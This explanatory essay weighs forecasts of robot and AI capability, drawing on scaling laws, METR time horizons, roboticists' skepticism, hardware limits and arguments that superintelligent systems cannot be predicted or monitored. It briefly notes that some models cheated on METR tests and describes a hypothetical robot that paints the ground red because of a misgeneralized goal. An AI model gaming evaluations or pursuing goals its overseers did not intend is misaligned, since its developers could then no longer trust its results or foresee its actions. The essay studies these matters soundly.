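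On a physical arm, success rose with model size, but the largest model picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in only 27% of its attempts. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, which takes written instructions instead of a photograph. It succeeded in 53% of its attempts to pick and place an object but in none of its attempts to lift one, even though picking something up involves lifting it. They suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. An average trend across tasks would hide that gap.

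More computing may not be enough to continue these trends, because building more data centres does not supply new robot data. Zholus and colleagues trained on the same recordings several times over and think further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data.

Genewein and colleagues take a similar middle position on AI in general. They write that scaling laws have predicted abilities very well over a limited range, but that simple ones break down in some cases. They see more promise in "benchmark stitching", a recent method that puts the scores of different models on different tests onto a common scale, so that forecasts can continue after one test becomes too easy.

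### Time horizons

Forecasters use scaling laws to predict the effects of more data or computing. They can also plot ability against time without modeling the causes of improvement. For this, they need a measure that stays meaningful when systems improve a thousandfold, unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100.

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. An AI agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds in half its attempts at tasks that take software engineers an hour. The agent itself may finish them in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mostly on software tasks. METR (2026) found a similar doubling time of 196 days when it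 combined its old estimates for early models with new ones from an updated set of tasks.

METR fits the horizon with a formula that can be written as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β · log₂(h/t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% success then has a horizon of about 12 minutes at 80%, which matches the fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. At 99% the same formula gives about 18 seconds. Few people would want a machine that fails half the time to carry a patient or a pan of hot oil, so the headline horizon greatly overstates what a robot could safely do alone.

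The horizon is also a limited measure of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that an eight-hour horizon means roughly what a new employee or outside contractor could do in eight hours, not what someone who knows the job could do. The longest tasks in METR's original set took people about 16 hours, so the set cannot measure much longer horizons. A few recent measurements are also disputed because some models cheated.

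### Trends in driving and robotics

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time horizon measurements beyond software, using existing tests and public data. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR found no field in which progress had clearly fallen below an exponential trend, and suggested that horizons now measured in seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years.

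Driving is the only physical work in the comparison done outside a simulator, and it improved much more slowly. METR used a website that collects reports from Tesla owners to find the distance between disengagements (moments when the human driver takes over), then converted that distance into driving time. The horizon doubled about every 20 months. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), lists it as 93 minutes.

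For driving, METR assumes failures happen at a constant rate. If the average time between them is k, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/k), and the 50% horizon is k · ln 2. A horizon of 93 minutes means a takeover about every 134 minutes on average. For a 99% chance of needing no help, the car could drive for only about 80 seconds. To complete a 93-minute journey with that reliability, it would need to go about 69 times as long between takeovers. At one doubling every 20 months, that would take about ten years.

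This calculation is easy to misread because it counts takeovers rather than crashes, and many drivers take over early out of caution. Owners may also use the software only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is. The trend also covers only Tesla's product. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the figures METR would need. So even for a physical task with years of public data, the best available trend does not show what the best system can do.

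The evidence is thinner for robot arms. Hobbs and colleagues list a 50% horizon of 1.8 minutes, doubling every six months, on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks such as moving and placing objects. METR had no human timings for these tasks, so it used the length of the recorded demonstrations instead. It also lacked results for individual tasks, so it could not check whether the longer ones were harder for the robots.

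That check is important because METR dropped video comprehension from its main analysis after finding that models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Physical work may well have the same problem. Threading a needle takes a few seconds and vacuuming a large carpet takes half an hour, but vacuuming has been the easier job for robots, which have done it for years. If a chore's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, knowing that the horizon has doubled doesn't help much in predicting which chores robots will learn next.

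Hobbs and colleagues use these trends to build four scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls after the horizon doubles once more. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In the third, the present rate continues, and in the fourth, each doubling is 10% quicker than the last.

Applying those rules to the robot arm for five years gives a time horizon of 3.6 minutes if progress stalls, a little over an hour if it slows, and about 31 hours if it continues. The figures here are calculated from the rules and are not OECD projections. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (6 months, then 5.4, then 4.9 and so on), so infinitely many fit into 60 months. No robot will have an infinite time horizon in five years, so that curve must fail somewhere, but the trend doesn't show where. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively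 arbitrary.

Hobbs and colleagues describe less capable robots in their written scenarios for 2030 than their arithmetic implies. If progress continues at today's pace, they expect AI systems to do many month-long professional tasks on computers but still struggle to generalize to complicated real-world settings. They expect robots to handle complex work in changing surroundings across many industries only if progress accelerates, and even then they expect most robots to lag behind people unless built for the particular job. They give no probabilities for the four scenarios, but conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of them. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

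## The view that physical work will hold robots back for a long time

Some leading roboticists expect robots to improve much more slowly than the trend lines suggest. Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over human manual work within decades. Brooks built humanoids at MIT and now makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid companies for investors. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that humanoid surgeons and butlers will not arrive within ten years.

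Neither man thinks capable robots are impossible, but both think physical work requires data, senses and hardware that language models never needed. For safety planning, it matters which of these obstacles will last. A company can end a shortage of data by paying for more, but the physics that makes a heavy robot dangerous when it falls will not change.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this case. He wrote a pessimistic report on artificial intelligence in 1964, which the RAND Corporation released the next year over the objections of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, according to Brey (2001). Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

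Most AI researchers of the time treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules. Dreyfus objected that skilled people don't work this way. A good carpenter planing a board feels the blade catch and eases off, without consulting a rule about how hard to press. A programmer who tried to write such a rule would need exceptions for knots and damp wood, then further rules for recognising when each exception applied, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and habits, which computers lacked, make a few things in any situation stand out as relevant.

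The AI researcher Seymour Papert thought this was beside the point. In Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he says that deciding whether a mechanical arm can move fast and precisely enough to catch a ball is a routine technical problem, and that existential philosophy cannot be relevant to it. He was right about the arm, but a fast enough arm does not mean that the robot can tell a thrown ball from a thrown cup of tea, and Dreyfus was mainly concerned with that kind of knowledge.

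Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. Hand-written rules never gave computers everyday common sense, and Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, accepted his arguments and predictions while finding three essential faults in his book. Large language models are a much bigger problem for his position, because they write fluently and answer everyday questions without ever having had a body. Brooks says this astonished most researchers, including him, because everyone had expected language to need grounding in experience of the world.

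Robots have bodies and are always in some situation. If Dreyfus was right about skill, his argument supports training robots by letting them act and gives little reason to think they will fail.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the current example of language models that can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but cannot write down the answer with a pencil.

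The usual explanation is that natural selection has had many millions of years to refine seeing, balancing and grasping, so these abilities feel effortless even though they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it, so engineers can match human performance with less work. Marvin Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best, which would explain why they keep underestimating how difficult it is.

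This explanation fits poorly with the order in which robots have gained skills. Walking is far older than tool use, yet robots now run and dance well but still struggle with tools. Recognising faces and understanding speech also feel effortless to people, and computers learned to do both years ago. The supply of practice data explains these cases better. In AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin attributes the sudden improvement in humanoid walking to better hardware and controllers that engineers train in simulation. Handling objects is much harder to simulate, so robots get far less practice at it.

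People may also remember Moravec's paradox because its examples are surprising. They seldom mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a short list, or tasks that are hard for both. The paradox is a useful warning against judging robots by human standards of difficulty, but planners can't use it to predict which physical skill robots will learn next.

### Touch and hands

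Brooks's own argument, which does not depend on evolution, begins with three great successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form suited to human senses or language. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image networks used convolution, which applies the same detectors across the whole picture, so they recognise a cat wherever it appears. Language models break text into words and word fragments from a set of about 50,000. People already knew how to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it back.

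Brooks argues that human dexterity depends heavily on touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. Figure and Tesla train their humanoids largely on video of people working, which doesn't record touch. Brooks concludes that no amount of such video will make a robot dexterous.

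Brooks's point about data formats is the weaker part of his argument. Since about 2020, image networks called vision transformers have matched convolutional networks when trained on enough pictures, despite having much less built-in structure. More data partly replaced the engineering that he considers essential.

The match test is also limited evidence. The woman still lit the match in under half a minute, and she had learned the skill with feeling in her fingers. One reader of Brooks's post objected that a machine might learn the same task from different inputs. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against training on ordinary camera images and did not rule out other sensors.

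Three months later, Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with a key, which Holson considered extremely hard without force sensing. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. A robot can apparently memorize a delicate movement without much sense of touch. But Brooks also gives the example of reaching into a bag and finding the right object by feel, which can't be memorized. A camera outside the bag can't supply the information that touch would, however large the network that processes its images.

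This obstacle is permanent for a robot that relies on outside cameras, but adding good touch sensors could remove it. Current sensors are not good enough. Second Thoughts reports that some companies have fitted thousands of them into a single robotic fingertip, but none of these fingertips can withstand heavy use. Brooks says the dominant robot hand is still two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

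Researchers have also begun to collect the missing data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Planners counting on robots to stay clumsy should probably watch the price and working life of such sensors at least as closely as the size of the neural networks.

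### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares the data behind language models with the data available for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model on text and images. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings. Goldberg calculates that, at that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

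The figure is rough, and Goldberg describes it in his interview with The Robot Report as covering only text, but it is about the right size. Someone who read 250 words a minute nonstop would read 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is the right order of magnitude for the text used to train a large language model.

The 100,000-year figure works as a forecast, though, only if data collection never speeds up. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount each year, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. With tenfold growth each year, they would need six. Goldberg knows this, and his editorial is mostly about how to collect data faster.

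Goldberg doubts the two most popular shortcuts. The first is simulation. Grasping depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points of contact, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The second is online video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but a flat image does not show exactly how fingers moved in three dimensions, and he does not expect computer vision to recover those movements precisely in the foreseeable future.

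It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* offers a more hopeful calculation. It assumes that a robot needs two trillion useful pieces of data, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2, and that one robot records ten a second. A robot working without a break would take about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and useless recordings raises this to roughly 70,000. Using a thousand robots, then dividing by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video, reduces it to 0.7 years.

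The last two steps are too generous. Ten years of simulation and ten years of video for each year of robot data make 21 years, not 100, so the project would take 3.3 years instead of 0.7. That is still far less than 100,000 years. The more serious uncertainty, which It Can Think acknowledges, is whether a year of simulation or video can replace a year of robot data. It may not if the hard part of robotics is contact between a gripper and an object. The thousand robots would also have to do varied work in varied places, at a likely cost of about a billion dollars.

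The best evidence so far that human video can replace some robot data is Figure's test in unfamiliar homes, where the robot did far better when it had been pretrained on recordings of people. The result comes from Figure itself. The robot could mostly see what it was doing in these chores, so the result counts more against Goldberg's doubts about video than against Brooks's argument about touch.

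The amount of such video is also growing quickly. Figure has 86,000 people recording for it in a week. Assuming each contributes one hour, the company would collect almost ten years of video a week and reach 100,000 years in roughly two centuries. At ten hours each, it would take about twenty years. However, video of people still lacks the motor commands that Goldberg wants.

Companies disagree about simulation. In KrASIA's *Galbot’s humanoid robots do the boring stuff, and that’s the point*, the Chinese robot maker Galbot says that computer-generated data makes up most of its training data and helps its robots generalize. But when Understanding AI's reporter visited a pharmacy warehouse in May 2026, Galbot still had to train its robot on every new product, which the company said took only five minutes. Xinrui Bi of AgiBot, another Chinese company, says in *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons,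 but still can’t multitask* that robots cannot yet run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data".

Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work before they are general-purpose and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. To make such robots reliable enough to sell, he combines machine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test and repair separately.

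Ambi's 22 years of data average about seven seconds per package, and nearly all of it comes from one kind of job. The data therefore has little variety, and Lin and colleagues found that variety was what mattered. Goldberg expects companies to move gradually from one task to similar ones, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them. He also accepts that learning from data will eventually surpass traditional engineering and produce general-purpose robots, so he and the optimists mostly disagree about when this will happen.

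### New objects and long jobs

More data would help most if robots could apply what they learned from one object to another. Understanding AI describes an economic problem for robots that can't. A company can teach a robot almost any single task with enormous effort, but ordinary automation has usually already taken over the tasks that are worth that much effort. The remaining work varies too much for fixed machines, and often for current AI too.

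The companies' own measurements fit this account. Rivière and Denain collected the following results, all of them company claims.

| Company | Task | Reported success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA | Folding napkins | 99.4% | One kind of item, over 24 hours |
| CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | One factory job |
| Figure | Sorting packages | 95% | One hour, no new kinds of package |
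| Physical Intelligence | Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Simple garments |
| ByteDance | Threading shoelaces | 83% | No test on other shoes |
| Physical Intelligence | Folding harder garments such as jeans | 75% | Many times slower than a person |
| Physical Intelligence | Tasks from Holson's first list | 52% on average | Separate training for most tasks |

The companies chose their own tasks and scoring, so the table cannot show exactly how much variety reduces performance. Some of the claims are also hard to interpret. DYNA's robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, which the company puts at 60% of human speed. By that figure, a person would need about a minute per napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the robot spent much of the day waiting.

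There is better evidence that broad training helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained on a single task each, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. After further training on each task, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. Rivière and Denain also report Physical Intelligence's claim that a later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

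The newest claims are stronger. In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced that its model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon claimed that its model could do the same after a single video, for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. If independent tests confirm this across many kinds of task, poor generalization will look like a temporary problem. But Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that his company has basically solved the problem of changed backgrounds and that other changes are still hard, such as giving a robot a backpack with buckles after it has learned to pack a lunchbox into one with a zip.

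In KrASIA's *Is the frontier of humanoid robotics shifting from hardware to intelligence?*, Galbot founder Wang He thinks robots should meet a higher standard and manage common skills that nobody has specifically taught them. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* adds that homes and building sites vary far more than roads, where self-driving cars have needed huge amounts of data.

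Long jobs need memory as well. A robot assembling a cupboard has to keep track of which screws it has already tightened, including those it can no longer see. A language model can keep a long conversation in its working memory, but a robot's sensors may produce a terabyte of data a day, or about ten gigabytes every fifteen minutes. Physical Intelligence's latest model compresses its observations into written notes, and its memory can cover up to fifteen minutes of activity. DYNA's 24-hour run needed hardly any memory, because the robot could handle each napkin without a record of the earlier ones.

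Language models may be able to do much of the planning for long physical tasks. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave longer planning to general AI companies. Language models can already give detailed instructions for cooking a meal or assembling furniture. But people often change a plan because of something they feel with their hands. A plumber who feels an old pipe start to give will stop and replace it, whereas a planning program can respond only if the program controlling the robot's hands detects the movement and reports it. Better communication between the two programs might be enough, and nobody has identified a principle that prevents it.

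### Heat, wear and falls

Hardware is a separate source of delay. A human-sized robot produces about twice as much heat as a person and cannot sweat to cool itself. According to an analyst cited by Understanding AI, Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could once carry a small box for about five minutes before it had to cool down for at least thirty. By July 2026 it could work for five to fifteen minutes and then rest for ten. Within a year or two, the share of time it could spend working had risen from at most 14% to between 33% and 60%. Heat still limits this robot, but the rapid improvement suggests that ordinary engineering can reduce the problem.

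Batteries seem even less likely to hold robots back for long. Two-legged robots typically run for a few hours on a charge, but a company can swap their battery packs or power them by cable. UBTECH's Walker S2, a Chinese humanoid, already changes its own battery, according to Scientific American.

The danger of falling is harder to eliminate through engineering. Most humanoids stay upright only while their motors keep correcting their balance, so they collapse if the power fails. Brooks points out that doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, so its motors need about eight times as much energy to move it in the same way. A fall releases sixteen times as much energy, because the heavier robot also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

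However, the cube law applies only when engineers enlarge the same design. Jacobs, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, gives the G1's height as about 4 feet and its weight as 77 pounds. At the height of Tesla's Optimus, 5 feet 8 inches, the same design would weigh about 220 pounds (100 kilograms), but Optimus weighs only 125 pounds (57 kilograms). Even so, Optimus would release up to 480 joules if it toppled over, as much as a ten-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five metres. Only part of that energy would reach someone standing nearby, but it could easily be enough to injure a child.

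Engineers can soften a robot's surface, make it lighter or give it wheels. 1X has made its household humanoid light and yielding, yet it is excluding families with young children from its testing programme. Wheels remove most of the risk of falling but cannot climb stairs. Biswas says in AIhub that humanoids are rarely the best choice for a job today, and that a wheeled robot with a stable base is much easier to control for picking things up and moving them. Much of the roboticists' case is therefore about humanoids in particular. Amazon and Boston Dynamics already have machines of other shapes handling goods in warehouses, so planners can't assume that capable robots are decades away just because humanoids are said to be.

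### From a working robot to a common one

Even a robot that works well may be slow to spread. Jacobs reports an estimate by Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey that the robot accounts for only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deployment. Halving its price would therefore cut the total by only about 10%. Most of the rest pays for systems that protect people from heavy, fast equipment. Lighter humanoids might need less protective equipment, but only if manufacturers can show that they are safe to stand beside.

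Reliability also takes time. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a rule from Brooks that robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. For a robot that handles 1,000 items a day, the ten years from 99.9% to 99.99% would reduce failures from about one a day to one every ten days.

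Brooks bases the rule on long experience, and it roughly fits self-driving cars, but it doesn't explain why the delay should stay the same when the methods change. A fleet of robots that shares its recordings can learn from every robot's mistakes, which most earlier machines couldn't do. But rare failures are also rare in the data, so each extra nine of reliability may well need about ten times as much experience as the one before.

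Some robot-learning companies expect better AI to shorten the whole process. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has. Sequoia is an investment firm and both men work for a company that sells robot intelligence, but teleoperation provides a partial test of their claim. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job and the software is what's missing. People have tidied rooms and served drinks this way. An operator's failure is weaker evidence that the body is inadequate, because the operator may have failed for lack of a sense of touch through the controls.

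Software can also compensate for damaged hardware. Rivière and Denain cite Skild AI's claim that its controller adapts to jammed motors and even missing limbs. It is less clear what AI can do about unexpected failures. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids had begun to collapse when they crouched but worked normally once they stood up again. Its engineers eventually traced the fault to a leg circuit board that had flexed over time until crouching disconnected a cable. Understanding AI uses this case to argue that faster progress in AI will not necessarily speed up progress in hardware.

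The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, but a robot that takes one step a second completes ten thousand in under three hours. Agility could have reproduced the fault on a test stand within days if anyone had known to look for it. An AI system that suggested more of the right tests could save months of this kind of work. It would save much less time on problems caused by slow wear, unless engineers found a trustworthy way to make parts wear faster in tests.

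## The view that the limits of very capable machines cannot be foreseen

Roboticists who expect slow progress point to obstacles in robots that engineers have built or can already imagine. A far more capable machine might get around those obstacles in ways nobody has thought of. Some AI safety theorists conclude that people cannot know such a machine's limits in advance. If they are right, safety planners cannot rely on any list of things future robots will be unable to do.

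Four arguments support this view. Each proves something, but usually less than people take it to prove.

### Turing on what machines will "never" do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed people who grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do some particular thing. His examples include having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought most of these claims rested on an unspoken argument from experience. His reply runs roughly as follows:

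1. People conclude that machines can never do something because no machine they have seen can do it.
2. The machines they have seen are a small and unrepresentative sample of the machines that are possible.
3. So their experience does not justify the word "never".

The machines of Turing's day were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for even a slightly different one. People assumed that all machines had to be like this, although many of these limitations came from very small memories. Turing compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

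The reply works well against someone who has seen only welding arms and decides that robots cannot fold towels, but less well against Brooks, who bases his doubts on the lack of touch data in ordinary video. If that lack holds robots back, it will also hold back robots that nobody has seen yet, as long as they learn from the same kind of video. The reply also counts against confident optimists, because a small sample of robots is no better evidence that an ability will come soon than that it will never come. Turing did not think the reply ruled out forecasting, and in the same paper he predicted what computers would be able to do in fifty years.

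Turing also answered Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If this were true of every machine, designers would know the limits of what they built. Turing replied that the evidence Lovelace had seen gave her no reason to expect originality, but did not show that it was impossible. With enough memory and speed, the Engine could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns. He added that machines often surprised him, because people do not instantly see everything that follows from the facts they know, and so a programmer can write every instruction without knowing the result.

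Turing illustrated this view with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. At two seconds each, a thousand years of questions would cover fewer than two in every million possible numbers. Yet anyone could predict that the next reply would have sixteen digits and arrive within two seconds.

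### Popper and the invention of the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper was arguing against theories of history such as Marx's, which claim to predict the future of society from laws or trends. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument from the preface to Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
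2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Replacing "the course of history" with "what robots will be able to do" gives an argument about robots. The first premise becomes even more plausible, because a robot's abilities depend directly on what engineers know.

Popper supported the second premise by pointing out that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. By explaining the rim, the spokes and the hub, the speaker invents the wheel, so no one can invent it later.

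Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof. He offered a formal proof of a narrower claim, that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this claim from the same preface. By itself, the claim does not rule out an outside observer predicting those results.

The wheel example applies only to detailed predictions. Without inventing anything, MacIntyre's speaker could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. The same is true of AI research. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network in 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. Most of the gain came from many small changes to methods, and people could extend the trend without knowing those changes in advance.

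Such a forecast assumes that researchers will keep finding small improvements at about the same rate. Popper's argument is much stronger if useful general-purpose robots need a new kind of method, as Holson thinks, because the rate at which engineers refined the old methods is a poor guide to when somebody will find the new one.

This view is strongest against predictions that something will remain impossible. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food. Someone who says that robots will always lack a certain skill risks the same mistake, unless no discovery could remove the obstacle.

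Popper himself accepted that we can predict what will happen under precisely stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also reports the philosopher Hudelson's objection that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible. Both points allow for scaling laws.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. Holson may have undermined his own forecast in a similar way by publishing challenges that gave companies specific tasks to train their robots on.

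### Predicting a better player

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that machines more intelligent than people would make the future unknowable. Authors who tried to imagine it, he wrote, felt "an opaque wall across the future". The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea more precise, and games such as chess show it clearly:

1. Anyone who could always predict a stronger player's next move could play that move themselves.
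2. They would then play as well as the stronger player.
3. They do not play that well, so they cannot always predict the move.

The result of a chess game is much easier to predict than its moves. The Elo system rates players' strength from their past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points a game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. Calculating this doesn't require understanding any of the moves. Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that the developers of the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which move their program would choose, only that it would try to win.

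Yampolskiy suggests measuring this kind of unpredictability by how far an observation changes someone's beliefs. By this measure, a spectator can find the program's moves hard to predict even when she is confident that it will win. If she thinks it is equally likely to play any of thirty moves, learning which one it plays changes her beliefs by log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If she is 99% sure that it will win, learning that it won changes them by log₂(1/0.99), or less than 0.02 bits.

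An observer can predict that a chess program will achieve its goal because everyone knows what that goal is. People often don't know what a trained AI system's goal is. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine engineers who train a robot to find a red square in a maze. Outside the maze, the robot finds some red paint and covers the ground with it, because training gave it a preference for red ground and not for solving mazes. An observer who predicted that the robot would achieve its goal would have been right but still badly surprised by what it did.

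### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the point about better players into a general claim. Nobody, he argues, can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its final goals. He proves this by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
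2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step ignores time and effort. A clerk with a copy of the program, who need not be especially clever, could in principle work through its calculations with pencil and paper and predict every decision correctly, perhaps after millions of years. The proof supports only the claim that nobody can make these predictions unaided and quickly enough to use them. That is still a serious problem with a robot that acts within seconds.

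The contradiction also rules out only perfect prediction. The conclusion would still be true if people could foresee 999 of a machine's next 1,000 decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* bases its version of the proof on the idea that an intelligent agent needs a good model of its surroundings. A less intelligent observer has a worse model, so it cannot reproduce the one that guides the agent's actions. But an observer rarely needs the whole model. A tourist who knows a city far less well than a taxi driver cannot predict the route, but can predict that the taxi will reach the airport and will not cross the river where there is no bridge. The essay also claims that people will get worse at predicting what AI systems can do, and cites the common surprise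 at the abilities of recent AI models. That surprise is good evidence that many forecasts were poor, but only weak evidence that better ones are impossible.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start instead from the premise that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If there were a simple method for predicting whether a system would act harmfully, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and know the result of its own thinking in advance. They conclude that no such method exists. They admit that they cannot derive their premise from anything more basic. A bigger difficulty is that some predictions hold whatever the system decides, just as a diner who is still choosing between pasta and ratatouille can be certain that she won't eat tonight's dinner on the Moon.

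Alfonseca and colleagues use an argument from computer science to show that no method can sort all AI programs into safe and unsafe. Such a method would have to classify an AI program that runs some other program and starts hurting people if that other program ever stops. It would therefore also reveal whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that, by the same reasoning, no method can recognise every program that behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They still put the burden of proof on developers, because a very capable system could probably run any program.

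In later work, Yampolskiy moved from actions to abilities. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can monitor an advanced system well enough to foresee all its new capabilities. He defines monitorability as a function

M(A): I → P(U)

where A is the system, I is the set of possible inputs, U is the set of advanced capabilities and P(U) is the set of all their combinations. Perfect monitoring would mean knowing, for every input, which combination might appear. This is a very high standard. Twenty possible capabilities already make more than a million combinations.

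His reasons are more persuasive than the definition. Some abilities appear only when a user happens to supply the right input, and a system that keeps learning can gain others after its release. Researchers have found that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way they score their tests, but he points out that this finding does not apply to abilities that nobody tests for. He concedes that scaling laws can predict general trends and that developers may be able to predict some specific capabilities. His argument gives good reason to think that any list of a robot's abilities is incomplete, but it does not settle whether tests can rule out one named ability.

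### A game that no player can save

Suppose the world's best chess program has only its king left, and its opponent has a king and a rook and is about to move. The opponent can force checkmate within sixteen moves, using a method that a beginner can learn in an afternoon. The beginner can't predict where the program will move its king, but she knows that if she plays the method correctly, the program will lose, as would any other player in its place.

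The arguments from Vinge, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy concern whether people can predict what a superintelligent machine will do. Someone who cannot predict any of a machine's choices can still know that none of the available choices leads to a certain outcome. Many people are therefore mistaken when they conclude from this unpredictability that nobody can know of anything the machine will be unable to do.

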